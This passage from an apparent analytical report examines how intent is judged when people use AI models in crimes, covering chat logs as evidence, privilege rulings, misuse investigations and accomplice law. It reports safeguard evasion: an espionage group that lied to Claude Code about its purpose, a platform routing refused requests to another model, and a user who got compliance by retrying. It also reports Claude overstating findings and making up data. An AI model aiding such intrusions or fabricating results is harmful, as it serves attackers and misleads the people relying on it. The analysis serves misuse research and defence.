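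The burning forest is in both versions, so the difference probably did Rinderknecht little harm, but such a difference could matter a great deal in a joint plan. If the user in the flat example had copied the model's message to the applicants into a new chat and asked for a shorter version, the lie would appear in the log as the user's own prompt. An investigator who searched only the user's prompts would find a clear statement of the fraud, and would need the earlier chat to learn that the model wrote it first. Copying the message would still be some evidence that the user had read it.

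### Repetition, timing and conduct

Prosecutors can reply that they don't ask jurors to convict anyone on one prompt. When Haney pointed out that many people were searching for news about the Palisades Fire, Montevidoni said that Rinderknecht's searches stood out for their timing, their number and the days over which he made them. Likewise, a single chat request for a burning city may be a joke, but dozens on the same theme are unlikely to be a passing whim. Repetition can't rule out venting, though, since people who vent tend to do it repeatedly.

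A prompt is better evidence of a user's state of mind when it was written close to the act. He asked the cigarette question within minutes of the fire, so it is good evidence that he was thinking about blame then, whatever his reason. The painting came almost six months before the fire, and the prompts about DoorDash's chief executive came months after it. Those later prompts are alarming, but his anger in the summer of 2025 is weak evidence of what he wanted the previous New Year's Eve, especially since he had by then spent months under investigation.

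Matching conduct is usually the strongest reply, because it ties the words to something outside the chat. In November 2024, Rinderknecht told ChatGPT that he had burned a Bible and felt liberated. He had sent a family member a similar message in August, which makes it more likely that he really burned one rather than imagined it, though it doesn't show that he would burn a hillside. The defence could use conduct in the same way. Haney said that investigators had found no searches about arson or the best way to start a fire, and no purchases of fire-starting materials. This point is fair but not decisive, because a person can set dry grass alight with a lighter, without instructions.

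The same tests would separate the two histories in the flat example better than the conversation alone. If the user had asked three other chatbots about collecting several deposits, curiosity would be a poor explanation. If they opened a new bank account the day before the chat and emptied it the day after the money arrived, it would be hard to believe they thought the schedule listed viewings. If they returned four deposits as soon as an applicant complained, a misunderstanding would become more plausible, although a frightened fraudster might do the same.

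### Are chats with an AI privileged?

Privilege is a legal right to keep certain communications out of evidence. The best-known kind protects confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients about legal advice. People often ask chatbots questions they would ask a lawyer, such as the cigarette question. American courts have so far given little sign that such chats are privileged merely because they concern the law.

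In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read reports that Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had prepared with Anthropic's Claude. Heppner had written them about his possible defence after learning that he was under investigation, and agents had seized them. His lawyers objected, but Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect his chats and disclose them to others, including the authorities. Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but that could not make them privileged.

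Rakoff also rejected protection under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if they had, because the chatbot could then have resembled an expert assisting a lawyer.

A federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled differently the same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case, the company wanted records of how the plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare her lawsuit. The judge treated the records as protected work product. He described ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so using it did not count as disclosing her preparations to the other side.

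The two decisions disagree about what it means to share something with a chatbot, but they conflict less than they appear to. Warner was preparing her own case without a lawyer, and her claim rested on work product rather than lawyer–client privilege. Neither ruling binds other courts, and neither would much help someone whose chats came before any legal dispute, as most of those in the Palisades case did. In England, the Supreme Court held in *Prudential* (2013) that legal advice privilege covers advice from lawyers but not from accountants, so it is unlikely to cover advice from a chatbot.

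So if the flat user had asked the model whether taking five deposits for one flat was illegal, a prosecutor could probably show the jury both the question and the answer. If the model had said "yes" and the user had then written "use it", that exchange would be some of the best evidence of dishonesty in the case. If the model had wrongly told the user it was legal, that answer might be some of the best evidence for the defence.

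## How do AI companies judge intent when they investigate misuse?

An AI company usually starts with a suspicious chat and has to work out who wrote it, what they wanted and whether to stop them. In the Palisades case, by contrast, investigators had a suspect and searched his chats for a motive. A company can ban an account for breaking its rules without proving that anyone meant harm, so it can act on weaker evidence than a court can.

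### From a flagged exchange to a ban

Nobody at a large AI company could read every conversation, so a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) first checks whether an exchange looks like something the company prohibits. It can block the exchange, alert a reviewer or both. If the alert looks serious, investigators read the user's other conversations and search for connected accounts. They compare what they find with news reports, tips and information from other companies, then decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the authorities.

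| Step | What it can add about intent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The request resembles something harmful | Who asked, and why |
| Linked conversations | The user repeated the request, explained it or reworded it after a refusal | Whether the same person wrote all of them |
| Outside intelligence | Who the user works for, and what they did with the output | Whether the user knew the wider purpose |
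| Ban or referral | Nothing new, since it is a decision about the evidence so far | Whether a court would agree |

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, went through all four steps. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus, which could help scientists develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. Reviewers noticed that the scientists appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. They opened an investigation even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

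The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

Each step made the case look more serious, but Anthropic still does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The platform's developers clearly meant to get around Anthropic's restrictions, which is very different from meaning to release a virus. Their customers may have wanted only a grant.

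A user's other conversations can be much better evidence of intent than the flagged one, especially if the model has objected to something. In a case involving Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That is strong evidence that the user knew the claims might be untrue. The conversation about the flat contains no such evidence, but investigators might find that the user had asked for the same message about eight other flats.

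Sometimes no single exchange shows anything wrong. Anthropic found a studio in China using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which chatted with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, which many companion apps offer openly. The studio committed fraud by advertising the service as fully human and charging people to keep talking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes an approach based on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

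Outside intelligence can reveal who is behind an account. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a user in the Central African Republic. Most of the user's output read like the work of a local journalist, but the investigation connected the user to a Russian influence organisation. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. Outside intelligence can also show what happened after the chat, which the company can't see for itself.

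### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful plans are rare, so even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that a company has 10 million users, 100 of whom have real plans to hurt or defraud someone. Its detector catches 99% of those 100 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 people with real plans and about 10,000 without them, so the share of correct flags is:

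99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

The detector is still useful, because a person with a real plan is 990 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else (99% ÷ 0.1%). But the odds that any given user has a real plan are about 1 to 100,000 before a flag, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 100.

The company's response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking one reply to each flagged user would inconvenience about 10,000 innocent people, while reporting every flagged user to the police would mean reporting about 100 innocent people for each real planner.

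Further investigation can improve these odds a lot. Suppose that reading linked conversations lets investigators clear 99% of the innocent users, but they also wrongly clear 10% of the planners. Outside intelligence then lets them clear 95% of the remaining innocent users, and again they lose 10% of the planners:

| Stage | People with real plans | Innocent people | Share with real plans |
|---|---|---|---|
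| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After reading linked conversations | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| After outside intelligence | 80 | 5 | 94% |

These figures are invented, and they optimistically assume that each step makes different mistakes. A novelist whose murder scene sets off the detector may have many other conversations about murder, so the review could repeat the detector's error.

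The 99% detection rate is also optimistic, because people with harmful plans try to hide them. Anthropic says Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the requests did not reveal their purpose. Anthropic's report doesn't give a false alarm rate for its classifiers, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

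A good tip helps partly because investigators no longer have to start with all 10 million users. If a journalist identifies 20 accounts and half of them belong to real planners, the same detector would be right 99.9% of the time when it flagged one of the 20.

### Scoring intent separately from the model's help

After investigating a user, a company still has to decide how serious the case is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a scoring system that Anthropic developed for cyberattacks, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three parts:

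| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, their technical skill, intelligence about them and their attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

The total, from 0 to 100, places the case in a low, medium, high or critical tier. "Clarity of intent" is only one of four factors in the threat score, and Guru and colleagues don't say how many of the 35 points are for intent.

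Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any of them is zero. ARiES adds them instead. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces software that could spread between computers. Because the beginner has no harmful intent, a multiplied score could be zero even though the model has created something dangerous. An added score still draws attention to this case, and to that of a user who has an obvious criminal purpose and working malware but no known victim.

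An investigator can infer little about intent from the total score. For example, the beginner might get 5 for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 10 for impact. A determined criminal who got little help from the model might get 35, 5 and 10, which also adds up to 50. To judge what either person meant to do, an investigator has to look at the threat score, and preferably at the evidence behind it.

ARiES avoids one problem with CoTrace, in which the user's share of a plan falls when the model contributes more. In ARiES, the model's contribution can rise without lowering the score for the user's intent. This suits joint plans better, because having a capable assistant doesn't make a person intend a fraud any less.

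Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of attack techniques a user tried (0.27). One reason, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

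The clearest sign of a high-risk user was using the model to move around inside a network they had already broken into. Only 54 of the 832 did this, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Far more, 560, had used the model to develop malware. The difference is also relevant to intent, because a researcher might write malware to test a defence, but there are few innocent reasons to explore another organisation's network outside an authorised security test.

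The study can't show how well ARiES separates guilty users from innocent ones, because Anthropic had already banned everyone in it. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have left out the most ambiguous cases. Claude graded users' technical skill from their prompts and tool use. Removing that grade hardly changed the ranking, but investigators would need to be more careful about letting a model grade intent.

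### The November 2025 espionage campaign

One group received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

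Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a system to attacking it, using stolen credentials to go further, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the model spent 2 to 6 hours collecting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to keep.

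Guru and colleagues summarise the division of work between the operators and the model as "Human intent, AI execution". Anthropic gave the operators a total score of 100, which requires full marks on all three parts, including threat, even though the model had done most of the work.

This makes sense because someone can do most of the work in a plan without sharing its purpose. Suppose a thief hires a removal firm to empty a stranger's house. The removers carry out all the furniture, and the thief only gives them the address. If the removers believed that their customer owned the house, the theft is entirely the customer's, and criminal law would treat the removers as innocent agents. The espionage group likewise misrepresented its purpose to Claude. The lie is also evidence against the operators, since people who disguise what a job is for usually know they would be refused if they told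 the truth.

The counterfactual test from earlier leads to the same conclusion. If the targets had all asked for a security test, Claude would probably have done much the same work, because that was the sort of job the operators claimed to be offering. The operators would have had little reason to continue, since they wanted secrets that the targets did not want to give them. The harm therefore explains the operators' actions much better than the model's. This doesn't excuse the time the model's safeguards took to detect the campaign.

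The operators did not choose every step, though, because Claude often decided what to examine next. If it had disabled a hospital's computers by mistake, the operators would not have intended that result, although they might have been reckless about it. Because their overall goal was already harmful, they don't have the same innocent explanation for leaving the means open as the landlord whose agent takes five deposits overnight.

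Some outside security researchers doubted how independently the model had worked. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had not published technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which defenders could have used to check the company's account.

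The doubts about the percentage are reasonable. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The number of requests is also a poor measure of importance, because choosing one target may matter more than the next thousand automated steps. Some of the model's work was also worthless. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

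It is also hard for outsiders to assess who the group was, because the report states that the Chinese state sponsored it but doesn't set out the evidence. But if the model did a lower percentage of the hacking than reported, the operators did more of it themselves and would look no more innocent.

### Clear and unclear purposes

Two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report show how much the evidence of intent can vary. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news stories that favoured the Awami League, a political party, and attacked its opponents. The output included at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which the person meant to turn into videos for rural supporters with limited literacy.

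The operator had named their program "fake_news_3.py" and written that "no one knows the news is fake", which is very strong evidence of intent to deceive. Claude wrote almost all of the text, but the operator knew the stories were false and wanted people to believe them. That evidence covers only the operator, however. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the campaign, and the party could have benefited from the false stories without asking for them.

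In the other case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the same molecules could also lead to paralysing agents. The researcher cited articles about this double use, which shows that they knew about the risk. But a responsible scientist would cite those articles too, so the citations don't show that the researcher wanted anyone to exploit the risk.

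Anthropic banned this researcher for using Claude from an unsupported region. It could do that without deciding what they intended, so the ban is not evidence that it had decided. Breaking the regional rules is also weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because every scientist in an unsupported country has to break them to use Claude, including those working on ordinary medicines. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

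The user may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An investigator who read the chats of a researcher in that position could correctly conclude that the person meant no harm and still miss what the programme was for.

Anthropic also argues that openly malicious users tend to be unsophisticated, because more capable ones hide their intentions. This is probably true, but risky for an investigator to rely on. If an openly harmful request counts against a user and a harmless-looking one may be a sign of sophistication, an innocent scientist will have difficulty clearing their name. Suspicion has to rest on other evidence, such as a false account of who will receive the results.

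### Influence campaigns with unwitting staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns in which the people involved did not all share the same purpose. The operators of one, an Iranian campaign, used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The other was a Russian campaign in Latin America, which mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Russians appear to have controlled a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented person, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who did their research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. These recruits seem to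 have written much of what the centre published without AI.

An AI-text detector would therefore be of little help, since honest people wrote much of the material. The better evidence was in reports that the public never saw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write these reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content, though they did use it for some fake leaked documents.

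People reporting to a boss have little reason to hide their goals but good reason to exaggerate their success, so their reports are good evidence of purpose but less reliable about results. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also describes the updates to superiors as a source of information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

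OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest level it had disrupted. The scale does not measure intent, and Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation only Category 3 despite its operator's blunt admission.

### Can outsiders check the companies' conclusions?

A company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that harmful activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Someone could ask one chatbot about deposits and another about avoiding refunds, and neither company would see much to worry about. In the dating-app case, other companies' models suggested replies for paid workers and produced profile pictures. Anthropic could see the conversations Claude wrote but needed other evidence to understand the business.

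An account's messages may also come from several people, or from someone other than its owner. One account in Anthropic's biological cases was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If investigators treated those messages as one person's history, they could use one customer's remark to explain another's request. Criminals also use stolen access keys, which make their activity look like the rightful owner's. Anthropic found one hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Investigators who didn't check who was using a key could blame its owner for the thief's actions.

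The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Publishing these cases is a sensible way to warn other companies, but it probably makes intent look easier to judge than it usually is, because an operator who writes "no one knows the news is fake" makes a better case study than a user who types "use it". The reports don't show how often investigators looked into someone and found nothing wrong.

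A company also has an interest in how readers divide the blame. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign repeatedly describes the attackers as having manipulated Claude. The description fits the evidence, but it also emphasizes the attackers over the safeguards they got past. Anthropic does report some of its own failures. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user tried again. In another, it helped across many sessions without intervention.

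Outsiders can sometimes confirm parts of a report. Microsoft had already described a method that Anthropic later attributed to a Russian espionage group, and Anthropic's findings about a surveillance company matched an earlier investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. Anthropic also published technical indicators for many of its September cases, so other companies could look for the same activity on their own systems. Press coverage is a weaker check because only Anthropic has the chats. Most early coverage has to rely on the company's report, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* does for its account of the hacking cases.

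Technical indicators can help confirm that an attack happened and which servers it used, but they are much less useful for determining what a particular user intended. To judge intent, investigators rely on their interpretation of the conversations, and Anthropic gives a confidence level for some of its conclusions. For example, it had only low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Low confidence may justify warning other companies, but it is not enough for a criminal conviction.

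Courts seldom test these judgments. Many suspects live in countries that are unlikely to extradite them, and a company can close an account without a hearing. When Rinderknecht's case went to trial, his lawyer could question the agent who had reviewed his chats and offer the jury other explanations. But a user who loses an account after a misuse investigation may never learn which messages the company relied on or get to explain them.

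## What must a helper know or intend to be an accomplice?

Claude did most of the work in the espionage campaign, but only the people directing it could be guilty of a crime. If they had hired a human hacker for the same work, prosecutors would have asked whether the hacker was an accomplice. An accomplice helps or encourages someone else's crime with the state of mind the law requires. The accomplice can receive the same conviction as the principal, who commits the crime, so someone can be guilty of murder without touching the victim. Courts have disagreed for more than a century about what the helper must know or want, and their answers determine who, besides the user, might share the guilt for a joint plan.

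### The elements of aiding and abetting

A prosecutor usually has to prove that someone else committed a crime, that the defendant did something to help or encourage it, and that the defendant had the required state of mind. In American federal cases, the helper must take an active step to further the crime and intend to facilitate it, as Justice Elena Kagan explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014).

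A person can be an accomplice only if someone committed a crime. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, points out that this creates a difficulty with autonomous systems. If a machine did everything and no person had a guilty mind, nobody committed a crime, so nobody can have aided one. Likewise, in the flat deposits case, if the user honestly thought the schedule listed viewings, there was no fraud, and a friend who lent the user a bank account could not be an accomplice.

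The act of helping is much easier to prove. *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability* (Girgis, 2013) explains that almost any words or behaviour count as help if they could have contributed to the crime, even if the principal would have committed it anyway. Help with one part also counts as help with the whole. So a friend who only suggested charging £800 would have helped with the fraud in both histories, including the one in which the user had planned it all along.

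Since so little help is enough, the state of mind does most to separate accomplices from everyone else who happened to be useful.

### Purpose or knowledge?

Suppose a shop clerk sells a hammer to a customer who has just said he will use it to break into a house. The clerk knows about the planned crime but doesn't care whether it happens. The clerk is guilty of the break-in as an accomplice if the law requires only knowledge, but not if it requires wanting the crime to succeed.

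The best-known statement of the purpose test comes from *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a man named Regno, who sold them to a man named Dorsey, and prosecutors charged Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of the notes. Peoni knew that Regno might resell them, but Judge Learned Hand held that this was not enough, because an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni already had his money and had no interest in who held the notes next, so the court overturned his conviction.

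Other judges thought knowledge should be enough, because a seller who knows what the goods are for can refuse to sell them. Girgis quotes a list of 11 American rulings between 1870 and 1998 on whether knowledge is enough. The answers include "yes", "no", "usually", "sometimes" and "always".

*People v. Lauria* (1967) is a partial compromise. Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, which raises the same problem about a supplier's state of mind. The court rejected the charge but said a jury could infer purpose from knowledge if a supplier sold to criminals at inflated prices, sold something with no legitimate use, or sold far more than lawful demand could explain. The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for serious crimes such as distributing heroin.

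Section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code* adopts the purpose test, so an accomplice must act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. The drafters had considered including people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute rejected the idea. New York later created a separate and usually less serious offence, criminal facilitation, for people who believe they are probably helping a criminal and do so anyway. That seems a sensible way to punish indifference without equating it with committing the crime.

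*Rosemond* reduced the difference between requiring knowledge and requiring purpose. Justus Rosemond went to a drug deal with two others, and one of the group fired a gun. Federal law adds at least five years to a sentence for using a gun in a drug deal, but witnesses disagreed about who had fired. Kagan held that Rosemond could be an accomplice to the gun offence if he took an active part in the deal knowing in advance that a partner would be armed, even if he didn't want the gun there. Her example is a getaway driver who argues for robbing a convenience store but still intends the bank robbery when he goes along with his partners' choice of a bank.

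The knowledge must come while the helper can still act on it, for example by walking away. Justice Samuel Alito objected to this part of the ruling. He argued that someone who carries on because leaving would be dangerous still intends the crime, just as a man who steals bread for his starving family intends to steal it, though fear might provide a defence.

*Rosemond* covers people who take an active part in a crime. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the gun. So American law still hasn't settled whether a supplier who knows about a planned crime but is indifferent to it is an accomplice.

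### England and the Rome Statute

English courts used to convict people of crimes they had only foreseen. If two people committed a burglary together and one killed the owner, the other could be guilty of murder if they had realised this might happen. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that this had been a mistake. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. A jury can infer that intention from foresight, but cannot convict without finding it.

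This sounds like the American purpose test, but English law is stricter on indifferent suppliers, because they can intend to help without caring whether the crime succeeds. In a 1950s case, Mr Justice Devlin wrote that a person who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if they are interested only in the profit. Peoni's indifference would have been a weaker defence under Devlin's approach, although he knew much less about what would happen to his notes than the gun seller knew about the murder.

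International criminal law has the same dispute. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Coco explains that other international tribunals, applying customary law, have accepted knowledge that one is assisting a crime as enough. He imagines an intelligence officer who oversees an AI system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows that others could misuse it, and the government later uses the results to detain members of one group. Because the officer didn't act to help with persecution, he or she probably wouldn't be an accomplice under the purpose test, but might be under the knowledge test.

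Even the knowledge test could be hard to meet here, because someone can know that a system could be misused without knowing that anyone will misuse it. Coco adds that the unpredictability of AI makes knowledge difficult to prove. The officer's position is much like that of an employee who knows that some users of a chatbot will commit fraud, although these courts deal with genocide, war crimes and similar offences and would not hear a case about a flat.

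### How courts infer a supplier's purpose

Suppliers rarely write down that they want a crime to succeed, so courts look at what they sold and how they sold it. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the US Supreme Court refused to treat people who had supplied sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a wholesaler that had sold morphine to a doctor who supplied addicts. Sugar has many ordinary uses, but the doctor was buying far more morphine than his patients could have needed.

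Just Security compares two more recent prosecutions. Backpage was a website known for prostitution advertisements. Its chief executive and its sales director pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted three other executives, though it found one of them, Michael Lacey, guilty only of money laundering. FedEx faced charges in 2014 for delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies, despite repeated warnings from the authorities. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial in 2016. The two companies differed in three ways:

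| | Backpage | FedEx |
|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Staff edited advertisements to hide the sale of sex and coached advertisers on wording | It delivered parcels |
| Did it mainly serve criminals? | The coaching was useful only to people selling illegal services | The pharmacies got the same service as other customers |
| Was the business shaped around them? | It pursued prostitution advertising after a competitor, Craigslist, left the market | The pharmacies were a small part of its business |

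The cases differed in all three ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. No court acquitted FedEx. Prosecutors dropped the charges without giving a reason, though the judge had doubted they could prove that FedEx intended anyone to distribute the drugs illegally. The main charges against Backpage's executives came under a statute that makes it a crime to promote an unlawful business, so the executives were not strictly accomplices, but prosecutors had to prove a similar intent.

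The flat deposits example fits both columns of the table. The model's message to the applicants is as specific as anything Backpage's staff wrote, and it has almost no honest use. But the company behind the model offers the same service to everyone, and most of its customers want help with emails and code. A court would reach different conclusions depending on whether it looked at the message or the business. Florida's investigation of OpenAI also raises the question of whose state of mind would count as the company's.

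### Three civil cases about suppliers

The Supreme Court's latest rulings on suppliers come from civil cases, in which one party sues another for money or a court order. The rulings draw on the same legal tradition as criminal law, but they don't set the rules for criminal trials.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a U.S. Supreme Court case, relatives of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They said the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money. Congress had told courts to follow an earlier civil case about Linda Hamilton, who kept the accounts for goods her partner stole. He killed a man during a burglary, and although there was no sign that she knew of the killing, she was liable because she had knowingly helped with his thefts and violence was a foreseeable result. The Court found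 the platforms' position very different because they had offered ISIS the same service as billions of other people and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The justices warned that a broader rule could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

Mexico lost a similar case, *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It had sued American gun companies for supplying dealers that it said were known to sell to traffickers working for drug cartels. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had helped with. The companies had treated the suspect dealers like any others, and failing to police them was not enough to make the companies accomplices.

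*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) was a copyright case against Cox, an internet provider. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were allegedly sharing music illegally (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). In two years Cox cut off 32 customers for this, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, but they agreed that Cox had not intended to help anyone infringe.

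According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the ruling will make it harder to sue AI companies over users' copyright infringement. The ruling doesn't cover fraud or violence. Ochoa also criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells video recorders has no further contact with its customers, but a service provider can find out what a particular customer is doing and stop serving them. AI companies can do this more easily than Cox because their own systems receive each request and write the reply.

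### Wilful blindness

Wilful blindness can count as knowledge. Ochoa sets out the test from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. It isn't enough to be aware of an ordinary risk or to fail to notice something obvious.

Suppose the user in the flat example saw the words "the flat is yours" at the top of the message, realised five people were about to read them, and closed the window to avoid seeing the rest. That user would probably meet the test. A tired user who approved the message without opening it would not, because they neither believed it was false nor avoided finding out. Both users would have typed the same two words, so a prosecutor would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a later remark that it was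 better not to know.

A supplier who avoids learning what a customer is planning may count as knowing about the plan through wilful blindness. That doesn't show that the supplier wants the plan to succeed, so where the law requires an accomplice to have that purpose, the prosecutor still has to prove it. An active participant is in a weaker position, because under *Rosemond* knowledge is enough to show their intent.

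### The user, the model and the law of partnership in crime

If the user understood the message, there is little doubt that they are the principal. Some scholars would treat the model as an innocent agent, like a removal firm that unknowingly empties a stranger's house for a thief. Coco objects that an innocent agent is a person, while an AI system is an instrument. On his view, the user sent the false messages themselves, using the model as they might use a printer or a gun. He acknowledges that the choice makes little practical difference, because the user is a principal either way.

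The user could also be the innocent agent. Suppose someone at the deployer wanted to steal deposits and secretly instructed the model to propose the frauds and send the money to that person's account, while the user believed the schedule listed viewings. The person at the deployer would then have used both the model and the user to commit the crime.

Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. A user's apparent agreement with a model doesn't qualify, because the law requires a second person, and usually a second guilty mind. In England, someone whose only partner is a child under ten is not guilty of conspiracy. American federal courts have held that a person can't conspire with only an undercover officer, because the officer is pretending to agree. Under the *Model Penal Code* and in many states, one person's genuine agreement is enough even if the other is pretending.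 But the *Code* still requires an agreement with another person, so an agreement with a model wouldn't count.

This matters most when someone stops a plan early. Two people who agree to take the five deposits may be guilty of conspiracy before they send any messages. If one person makes the same plan with a model, prosecutors must look for another offence, such as attempted fraud or possessing the schedule for use in fraud. Two people who planned the fraud in a shared chat with a model could still be guilty of conspiring with each other, and the transcript would be good evidence of their agreement.

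Solicitation is the offence of asking someone else to commit a crime or to help with one. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the request must go to another person, so prompting an AI model isn't solicitation, however blunt the prompt. England has replaced the offence of incitement with offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which probably raise a similar problem because a model cannot commit an offence. Sending the prompt may still break another law.

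### If a person had written the messages

Now suppose that the user had sent the same requests to a human assistant, who wrote the same advertisement, schedule and message. The user's guilt would hardly change. Just Security makes this point about AI in general: a human accomplice would not reduce the principal's responsibility, and neither does a chatbot. But the assistant could now be guilty too, depending on what they knew and wanted:

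| The assistant's state of mind | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Thought the user had five flats to let | Not an accomplice |
| Strongly suspected a fraud and deliberately avoided asking how many flats there were | May count as knowing about it |
| Knew about the fraud but cared only about an hourly wage | Depends on the test |
| Knew about the fraud and wanted a share of the money | An accomplice under either test |

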